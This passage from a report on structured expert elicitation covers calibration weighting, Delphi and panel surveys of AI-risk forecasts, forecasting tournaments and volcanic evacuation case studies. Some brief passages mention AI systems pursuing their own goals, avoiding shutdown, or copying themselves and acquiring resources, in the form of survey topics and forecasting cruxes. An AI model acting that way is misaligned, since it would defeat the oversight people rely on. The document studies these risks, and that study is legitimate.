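One of the studies shows why pooling distributions helps. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The experts' best guesses averaged 533, while the medians of both pooled distributions were close to the true number, 200. Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is just as risky as averaging their best guesses. If one expert is 90 per cent sure that the answer lies between 0 and 1, and another that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6, where neither expects the answer to be.

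The comparison of errors somewhat overstates the benefit of performance weights, because the same questions set the weights and tested them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. According to a reply by Cooke (2008), Clemen believed the results would not differ significantly from those of equal weights. Cooke and colleagues later tested this by setting the weights on 80 per cent of each study's questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of 49 studies, which would be very unlikely if the weights made no difference. Their advantage came from narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.43, where a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5.

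Other critics doubt that there is any stable skill to measure. They argue that lasting differences between experts are too hard to pin down, and that a score may reflect a bad night's sleep or an unlucky choice of questions. Hanea and colleagues summarise this view but disagree with it. Cooke and colleagues tested it by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, so that each invented expert had a random mix of the panel's answers. The real panel's average statistical accuracy beat 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies. If differences between experts were only noise, that should have happened in two or three.

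This is strong evidence that experts differ, but weaker evidence that the differences last. Someone who is tired all afternoon will do badly on every question, and shuffling cannot separate this from a lack of skill. The researchers also estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. In the tournament, which covered a longer period, Hanea and colleagues put the best forecasters of one year into a special group the next year, without telling them. These groups had the smallest errors each time, though the advantage was not statistically significant. Adding Cooke's weights inside one such group helped slightly, but that gain was not significant either.

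Weights also cannot correct an error the whole panel shares. In one of the 58 studies in Cooke's 2022 update, labelled "Spain", five experts answered ten calibration questions. Their pooled ranges fitted the true answers so badly that statistical accuracy was almost zero with either kind of weight.

Cooke invented the model and co-wrote the main tests of it, although the data are public and anyone can repeat the analysis. Given this record, a laboratory that already has its experts' scores should use them, mainly to limit the influence of badly overconfident experts. A laboratory without scores loses less than the debate might suggest, provided it asks its experts for ranges.

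### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest structured elicitation on AI risk so far, covering 24 risks and drawing on 272 experts from 37 countries. Its three Delphi rounds ran monthly from September to November 2025, and the results were published in June 2026. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to rights or democracy.

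The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity. The first column of figures gives the probability if governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks, and the second gives it if they take practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | No additional measures (95% confidence interval) | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
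| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if no additional measures were taken. Even with additional measures, they gave every risk at least a 5 per cent chance.

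These intervals make the experts look more united than they were, because they measure how much the average might change with a different sample of experts and are a poor measure of how far apart the experts are. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, no risk was chosen by more than 27 per cent of them.

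"Catastrophic" is also a very broad term. One expert may have had a million deaths in mind and another $100 billion of fraud, and a minister would respond to those very differently. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when people testing the questionnaire pointed out that some current damage already exceeds that. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. A laboratory that writes its own question in an hour will make similar mistakes and is less likely to find them.

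The panel also judged who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. The researchers counted a consensus on these questions when at least 90 per cent of the answers lay within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority chose the median itself. Experts agreed mostly about extremes, reaching consensus on 81 per cent of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable". They generally considered users and the public the most exposed, and held the developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible.

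Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreement about vulnerability, which is largely factual because better evidence could show who is exposed, from disagreement about responsibility, which is largely about values. For example, more data would not settle whether a company that rents out computers should answer for what its customers' AI agents do to each other, because that depends on how much blame should attach to a distant cause. However, experts in the study gave one rating that covered who should act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm, and only the first of these is mainly about values. An emergency questionnaire should ask about the three separately, so that the laboratory knows which answers a test could change and which need a decision from someone with authority.

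The study included no calibration questions, so nobody can tell which of its experts to trust on probabilities. It warns that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). It also warns that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

### Estimating what AI adds to cybercrime

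Experts were still inconsistent when asked a narrower question. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) estimates how much AI helps attackers. For one type of attack, ransomware aimed at small businesses, the study used a version of IDEA. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part.

The researchers broke the attack into ten factors, such as the number of criminal groups, the chance of getting into a network and the damage from each successful attack. Experts estimated each factor five times, each time assuming that the criminals had an AI able to solve harder test problems. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lower and an upper limit, a level of confidence and a reason for each. Superforecasters then led a discussion, and the experts did a second round of estimates.

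One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, which, taken literally, means that AI would hinder the criminals. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. Either answer could reflect a real opinion, but a misread question or fatigue seems more likely. A form that flags such answers immediately would let the expert correct or defend them.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. Some did so consistently and others hardly at all, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. This is a doubtful test of an expert's quality, because a dissenter with better information is right to be confident. But it shows that a narrow range means different things from different experts, as it did among the economic forecasters.

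The experts' probability estimates were fairly close, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, were much further apart, and the gap grew as the assumed AI became more capable. If a laboratory has time for only part of the problem, these results suggest finding out how many people could use the new ability before refining the odds that one attack succeeds.

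To save time, the team also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this agreement is weak evidence because all five were the same model. Newer models may do better, but a laboratory that relied only on simulated experts could underestimate the danger and see no disagreement that would make it doubt the estimates. It is safer to use simulated experts to check whether the questions make sense. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from any part of the study.

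### Calibration questions for an ability nobody expected

Good calibration questions resemble the question that matters, and have answers that the organisers can check and the experts don't already know. Such questions are hard to find for a new AI ability, because it has no history of use and the experts may have memorised the published test results. Questions about older models have answers, but they may favour the wrong experts. Someone may have judged last year's systems perfectly by relying on limits that the new system has just passed.

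Cooke and colleagues observe that imagining an ideal but impractical experiment often leads to a similar one that someone has already run but never published. An AI developer usually has many unpublished test results, including failed attempts and measurements of how performance changes with more computing power. It could ask outside experts to predict those results, though its own staff would have to sit out or answer different questions.

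Even when an AI has a new ability, parts of the forecasting problem may be familiar. To forecast harm from an AI that finds software flaws, experts need to know how quickly criminals exploited earlier flaws and what share of companies installed a fix within a week. Because the answers are known, these questions can test how well an expert understands attackers and defenders. They don't test understanding of the AI, so the laboratory should apply the resulting weights only to the part of the forecast about attackers and defenders.

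Another option is to create the answers by running new tests. If the laboratory can run the model on ten small tasks overnight, the experts can predict the results in the evening, with ranges, and the laboratory can score the predictions by morning. The ten results would not be fully independent, because one misunderstanding about the model could spoil all ten predictions. The laboratory could still identify an expert whose ranges are far too narrow, and it would learn about the model at the same time.

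Whoever writes the questions can influence the result. Questions about past false alarms will favour sceptics and questions about past surprises will favour pessimists, so members of both camps should approve the list before anyone answers it. If they cannot agree in time, weighting the experts equally is better.

### How long it takes

Published studies show roughly how long structured elicitation normally takes. The 272-expert Delphi took three months to complete its rounds and another seven to reach publication. Ojanen and colleagues tested their questions at a meeting in October 2023 and sent the first questionnaire in April 2024. Murray and colleagues estimate that a study like theirs takes weeks or months of work. Cooke and colleagues say that most of the effort in using Cooke's model usually goes into formulating clear questions. The figures below are estimates, and those in the third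 column are for a laboratory that has already done all the preparation and asks no more than five questions.

| Procedure | Starting from nothing | Fully prepared | Main loss in a one-day version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 3 to 9 months | 8 to 12 hours for two rounds | Breadth of the panel and time to check others' reasons |
| IDEA | 3 weeks to 3 months | 6 to 8 hours | Each expert's own investigation |
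| Cooke's model | 1 to 4 months | 3 to 5 hours if the experts already have scores | Calibration questions that fit the new ability |

Recruitment takes a large part of this time. In the cyber study, nine of 43 people accepted. At that rate, if half of those who accept can be reached on a given day, a laboratory that wants nine experts has to approach about 86 people beforehand. Payment and a real emergency might improve those odds. The members also need permission to see confidential logs, and getting it can take months if government secrets are involved. They need a way to communicate outside the company's network, which an intruder may be reading.

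A laboratory can prepare questions in advance too. It cannot know what its next model will do, but it can write and test templates with blanks for the new ability and the systems that ability threatens. It also needs someone who can run the procedure. Cooke and colleagues consider the shortage of qualified analysts a greater obstacle than the time calibration takes.

With all this in place, one day is enough for a short version of IDEA. The laboratory could spend the first two hours sending out the logs and fixing the wording, and the next two collecting private estimates with ranges and reasons. After a discussion of up to two hours, limited to the largest gaps, the experts would answer again in private, and the analyst would pool their distributions. This schedule has room for at most about five questions. If each estimate and its reason takes five minutes, the 50 in the cyber study would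 take more than four hours per round.

The most serious loss is independent investigation. In a normal study, experts have days to look for evidence that the organisers did not send them. In a one-day version, they all read the same packet of logs, probably from the developer, and so share any mistake in it. The laboratory can reduce this risk by giving two members direct access to the system instead of the packet, and by keeping their findings from the others until everyone has submitted a first estimate.

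The people who can drop everything for a day may also include too many of the developer's own staff and too few people from hospitals or banks that depend on the system. A one-day result is therefore a better basis for a three-day restriction and a test than for a decision to publish a model's weights. When the test results arrive, the same panel can answer the same questions again in an hour or two.

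## What AI experts disagree about, and who has been right

A laboratory can better interpret a split among its experts if it knows how much AI experts usually disagree and which of them have forecast well before. The best evidence on how much they disagree comes from a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's members, method and first results.

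### A standing panel of 339 experts

In its first three rounds, or waves, the panel (LEAP) had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part. Members receive five or six questions roughly every month, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on them. Each question has rules for deciding the answer, so the organisers can later score the forecasts and pay prizes for accuracy.

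When a question is about a quantity, each expert gives a median forecast and a range that they think has a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer. The organisers fit a probability curve to each expert's numbers and mix the curves. Wallis showed that the variance of such a mixture is the sum of individual uncertainty and disagreement. Across all such questions in the first three waves, individual uncertainty made up 49 per cent of the variation and disagreement 51 per cent. Someone who consults only one expert, or collects only best guesses, therefore misses about half of the variation.

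The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts gave a best guess of 9 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 30 per cent or more. The typical expert's own range was almost as wide, from 9 to 28 per cent. Disagreement between experts accounted for 35 per cent of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 47 per cent for 2030.

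The even split depends on the shape of the curves the organisers chose, and it covers only questions about quantities. Many questions in an emergency need a single probability as the answer instead.

Experts' professions explained little of the disagreement. When Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups in pairs, 32 of 408 comparisons (about 8 per cent) showed a statistically significant difference, only slightly more than the 5 per cent expected by chance. A laboratory that invites a computer scientist, an economist and a policy researcher may therefore still hear the same opinion from all three.

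### Forecasts of harm in mid-2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters thought such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to happen by 2035, most probably through errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

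The panel also considered a much larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's probability, depending on how fast AI progresses by 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For the two later dates, rapid progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely. Two experts can therefore agree about how dangerous a given AI would be and still give very different forecasts, because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

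The median expert also gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50 per cent chance by 2030 and a 75 per cent chance by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the order did not count because the models were already on the market.

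The institute's summary of this wave doesn't report how much the experts differed. The dates 2028 and 2034 show how unsure a typical expert was, and a median of 62 per cent could come from a panel that agrees or from one that has split in two. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, reports a median probability of 60 per cent that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, six of which were still unsolved at the time. A quarter of the experts gave about 30 per cent or less, another quarter gave about 81 or more, and the most confident tenth gave at least 95.

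The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next wave, which ended on 7 July. That wave covered benefits such as longer lives and faster growth, so it does not show whether the access order changed anyone's view of the risks.

The evidence of how views moved before then is better. In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from summer 2025, rating AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. This supports the idea that forecasts converge as evidence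 accumulates, but the narrowing took nine months.

### Questions that people read differently

The organisers at first misreported one of LEAP's results. Panellists read three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI develops new cures for cancer on its own and outcompetes any human software engineer. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as closest to reality. The average expert predicted that 23 per cent would choose rapid progress, and Murphy and colleagues reported this share as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

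Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win. An expert who gives a figure of 23 per cent for "rapid" could be certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose it, or could see a 23 per cent chance that everyone would. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. In a later question about human-level AI, it avoided the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

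The critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. In that scenario, AI could complete about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A LEAP researcher replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true. The panel therefore disagreed about what AI could do in 2025 as well as what it would do by 2030.

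People also read the question about the Millennium Prize Problems in different ways. Many panellists who gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before awarding a prize. Their forecasts therefore partly reflected the time needed to award a prize, although LEAP's rules required only a credible report from the institute that someone had found a solution with substantial help from AI.

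Wording has affected larger surveys too. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare its results with those of a survey a year earlier. The median date by which machines would outperform humans at every task had moved 13 years closer, to 2047. But in the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap surprised the people who ran the survey, because an occupation is a set of tasks.

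The effect can be even larger for very unlikely events. In another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Before comparing forecasts, a laboratory could ask each expert to describe in one sentence an event that would make the answer "yes", and it should collect every answer in the same format.

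### What separates the camps

Clearer questions would not remove all the disagreement. In a report for the research organisation RAND, drafted mainly by language models and then checked and revised by researchers, Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. They trace much of this to three questions: whether current methods can reach human-level ability, how quickly new abilities spread through the economy, and how fast AI could improve once it helps to build its successors. All three are largely about causes. Koçak and colleagues, who analysed arguments from podcasts, also found that causes were the most common source of contradiction about existential risk.

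In LEAP's written answers, for example, one expert thought that progress since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another looked at almost the same period and called the progress "qualitatively immense". Showing them both the record again probably wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of what 111 AI experts know and believe. The experts fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that may escape control. Most, 78 per cent, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding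 shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

This link has at least two explanations. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about them. Familiarity with a theory also doesn't show that its predictions are right. A laboratory can still use a page of definitions to make sure that everyone on its panel understands the main terms, which removes one trivial cause of misunderstanding.

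### Whether debate narrows the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice given people who disagree about AI a long time to persuade each other. In 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments about threats to humanity. Specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6 per cent and superforecasters put it at 1 per cent, according to one of the organisers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

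The second attempt, in 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. The institute recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. At the start, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 per cent in the worried group and 0.1 per cent among the sceptics. After about eight weeks, the medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent.

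Lack of effort or understanding does not seem to explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about the long-term risk if it did or did not happen. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by an average of about 1 point, though one of the two possible answers might narrow it more.

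The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do severe damage to humanity, such as a major fall in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon the damage might come and how bad it would be.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle the whole argument about AI with one test. A laboratory in a crisis has an easier task, because it can ask what one model will do in the next 30 days. The Forecasting Research Institute's later work on biology suggests that such narrow questions are easier to resolve. A research group called Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from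 LLMs?* reports that the range of forecasts of the risk of a human-caused outbreak narrowed notably after the forecasters learned the results. But they also saw each other's forecasts at that point, so some may have changed theirs to fit in with the group.

### The record on AI progress

The 2022 tournament also provides the best comparison of specialists and superforecasters so far. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

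| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on every row, but both groups made the same error of underestimating AI. Any weighted average of their Olympiad forecasts would have been at most 8.6 per cent. An unlikely event can happen to a good forecaster, and the four results are not fully independent, since one general advance in AI would raise them all, but both groups' errors were in the same direction every time.

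Despite the specialists' advantage on AI, the two groups were almost equally accurate across the whole tournament. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the specialists were further off. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists may have expected more from new technology, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

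Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

Forecasters made a similar error about AI in a 2025 study of biological risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median specialist put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the forecasters expected AI to take years to reach that level, but testing showed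 that OpenAI's model o3 already had. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the test, while individual virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions from their own specialities.

Even so, the participants' work was useful because they had said in advance how the ability would change the risk. Once the AI had the ability, a government could start from a risk of 1.5 per cent instead of 0.3 without waiting for a new study. The higher figure may be wrong too, since the participants had misjudged the AI, but it is a better starting point than a forecast based on the AI lacking the ability.

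LEAP's members have also been too cautious about several near-term results. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 33 per cent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The test was small, and a reader commented that the score came from solving only five problems. In spring 2026 the experts forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

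Some forecasts have been accurate, and others have been too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median survey forecast for one very hard mathematics test was 40 per cent, and the best system scored 40.7. Forecasts for computer use and software engineering were also fairly close. The clearest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some company leaders have predicted too much progress. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk as saying in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, which it did not.

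These results suggest that expert panels tend to underestimate what AI will be able to do, especially more than a year ahead. They do not show that panels underestimate the harm AI will cause. A model can pass a virology test without anyone using it to start an epidemic, and a year without one is weak evidence about whether the yearly risk is 1.5 per cent. A laboratory has good reason to plan for a new ability to arrive sooner than its experts expect, but it should estimate the resulting harm separately.

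### Choosing a crisis panel

A crisis panel should include both specialists and superforecasters, since neither group has been reliably more accurate. Specialists predicted the AI results in the tournament better, while superforecasters predicted the outcome of Active Site's trial better than experts in biosecurity or virology. Because professions explain so little of the disagreement about AI, the laboratory should also check that the panel includes people with different answers to the disputed question. If everyone on the panel expects criminals to need months to use a new ability, the laboratory should look for a qualified person who expects them to need days.

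As with calibration questions, an expert's record should count only for the parts of a forecast that resemble the questions in that record. The laboratory should also compare each record with a simple extension of the trend, because an expert who cannot predict better than the trend adds little on questions where one exists. It should not use these records to decide who is right about the distant future, because accuracy on short-term questions in the tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks by 2100.

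The choice of members also determines how much disagreement the laboratory will see. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics'. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap shows how far apart informed people can be, not how far apart they usually are. In the tournament, the specialists' estimate of extinction risk was six times the superforecasters'. In LEAP's first three waves, experts and superforecasters did not differ statistically significantly in 69 per cent of comparisons, and in the ninth wave the superforecasters were more worried than the experts about a major harm event. The questions also differed, but anyone who had seen only one study would have a misleading idea of how the two groups compare.

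Experts also choose whether to answer surveys. LEAP's main candidate lists contained about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people completed a survey. Among respondents, 28 per cent had ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI catastrophe, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18 per cent of those invited but only 8 per cent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and their main results hardly changed. That is reassuring about the medians, but reweighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded, and a laboratory with six experts has too few people to use it.

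The laboratory can reduce the problem by choosing its panel before a crisis and recording who declined. If it finds during a crisis that an important view is missing, it can add someone who holds that view. The laboratory should use that person's forecast to help choose what to test, but leave the forecast out of the pooled one, because it invited the person for their conclusion.

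## Earlier emergencies in which experts split

Volcanologists, flu specialists and intelligence analysts had to advise officials in a hurry long before AI experts did. In the four cases below, they disagreed about a serious danger, and someone had to act before the facts were clear.

### Guadeloupe, 1976

Earthquakes became more frequent from July 1975 beneath La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. On 8 July 1976 the volcano exploded, and about 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. The prefect, who represented the French government on the island, had to decide whether to evacuate the whole danger zone. The scientists disagreed about whether fresh magma was rising. If it was, La Soufrière might erupt as Mount Pelée had on Martinique in 1902, when about 28,000 people died. Otherwise, the explosions came from overheated groundwater and mainly threatened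 people close to the volcano.

*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) lists what each scientist told the prefect and when. In July, Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of a Paris research institute, saw no sign of magma and considered a Pelée-style disaster extremely unlikely. According to Beauducel (2008), Tazieff announced that there was no risk at all to the population, then left the island. John Tomblin, a volcano expert from Trinidad who took over as adviser, was more worried. On 10 August he estimated a 25 per cent chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50 per cent chance of a large eruption. Multiplying the two gives a 12.5 per cent chance of a large eruption.

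Two days later, the scientists received a report that the volcano's ash seemed to contain fresh glass, a sign of new magma. The gas chemists had seen no change, and on 14 August the team agreed that the situation was serious but not immediately dangerous. *Le politiste face aux volcans* (Devès, Ribémont and Komorowski, 2021) describes how the scientists in charge reversed that advice the next day and told the prefect to evacuate the entire zone. The prefect ordered 73,600 people to leave within 24 hours, and all but about 2,000 had gone by nine that evening. On 16 August the prefect put the probability that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. In six days, a one-in-eight chance of a large eruption had become a near certainty in public statements, though no measurement justified such a change.

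The French president had visited in May and asked for a policy of zero risk. Such a policy sets the threshold for evacuation close to zero, so the prefect would have had to order one as soon as any credible expert could not rule out a disaster.

Tazieff returned at the end of August. He approved of the evacuation but denied that a catastrophe was imminent, and then argued in the press and on television with Claude Allègre, the institute's new director. *Challenges of Volcanic Crises on Small Islands States* (Komorowski, Morin and colleagues, 2017) reports that scientists often bypassed the prefect and spoke directly to journalists and the public. Officials demanded one clear answer instead of a range of more and less likely outcomes.

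On 19 September the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States reported that ash from the July explosion contained no fresh glass. The glass it did contain came from an eruption in about 1530. The prefect had already begun letting people return to some areas during the day, and the evacuation ended on 15 December. No magma reached the surface, and the volcano killed nobody. The evacuation cost about $342 million, not counting uninsured belongings and livestock.

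The decision to evacuate was reasonable given what the prefect knew. In 2007, Hincks and colleagues asked seven volcanologists to judge how strongly each kind of observation available in 1976 pointed to an eruption. Their model gave roughly a 40 per cent chance of a magmatic eruption within three months of 31 August 1976, and a 50 per cent chance of no eruption. The group admitted that it could not fully set aside what scientists had learned since, but even Tomblin's lower figure of 12.5 per cent for a large eruption was alarming. If such an eruption had killed one in ten of the people in the zone, that chance would mean about 920 expected deaths.

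The scientists' slowness to check the glass is harder to defend. It was the most important evidence in their dispute, yet the second laboratory's result came five weeks after the evacuation, which cost an average of nearly $20 million a week. An earlier negative result would have given the prefect a reason to reopen the safer areas sooner, though it would not have proved that the island was safe. Magma can stall underground, and many researchers now think it did.

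Even a better-run evacuation might have left some islanders suspicious. The authorities had already planned to move the banana port out of the evacuated region, and the residents' long absence helped them complete the move. Some residents concluded that the scientists had exaggerated the danger for political reasons. Komorowski and colleagues doubt that better information alone would have made people accept the decision.

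### Montserrat, from 1995

Soufrière Hills, a volcano on the nearby British island of Montserrat, began erupting in July 1995. By November, magma had reached the surface and was building an unstable dome of lava. Officials had to decide which parts of the island to close, and to reconsider whenever the volcano changed. They set up an exclusion zone in 1996, and Sword-Daniels (2014) notes that its boundaries shifted during that year and the next.

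The scientists advising officials on Montserrat used structured elicitation, weighting experts' judgments with Cooke's model. Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997), sent to the governments of Montserrat and the United Kingdom that March, summarises an exercise with 15 scientists, ten on the island and five in Britain. The observatory called the method experimental because nobody had used it in a volcanic crisis before, and treated the results as only part of what its chief scientist would use to advise officials.

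The exercise showed officials where the scientists agreed and where they did not. The scientists strongly agreed that the eruption would continue for some time. The average estimate was another 2.4 years, but the range extended to about 50 years. Opinions about explosive eruptions differed widely. The observatory blamed this partly on problems with the new method and partly on how little anyone knew about what causes such eruptions. It also admitted that its scientists had not recognised the build-up to an explosion in September 1996 while it was happening.

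The dome stopped growing in February 2010, almost 13 years after the overview. That was within the scientists' range but more than five times their average. An official who had seen only the average might have planned for people to return home in 1999.

On 25 June 1997, part of the dome collapsed and sent an avalanche of hot gas and rock down the volcano. It killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. Officials had already closed the area, so the deaths do not show that the forecasts were wrong. Some of the victims were tending crops or looking after their homes, and Devès and colleagues describe strong pressure to keep the airport and small industries running. Elicitation could help officials decide where to draw the boundary, but it could not provide other land to farm.

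From December 1997, a panel of scientists met every six months to estimate the risks more formally, and a British government committee took over the work in 2003. *Risk assessment case history the Soufriere Hills Volcano Montserrat* reports that the method for calculating risk levels has stayed the same since 1997. Officials could therefore tell whether the estimated risk had risen or fallen, which is hard when each new adviser uses a different method. Devès and colleagues credit the procedure with helping scientists explain their views to each other and to officials, and with keeping dissenting opinions on record.

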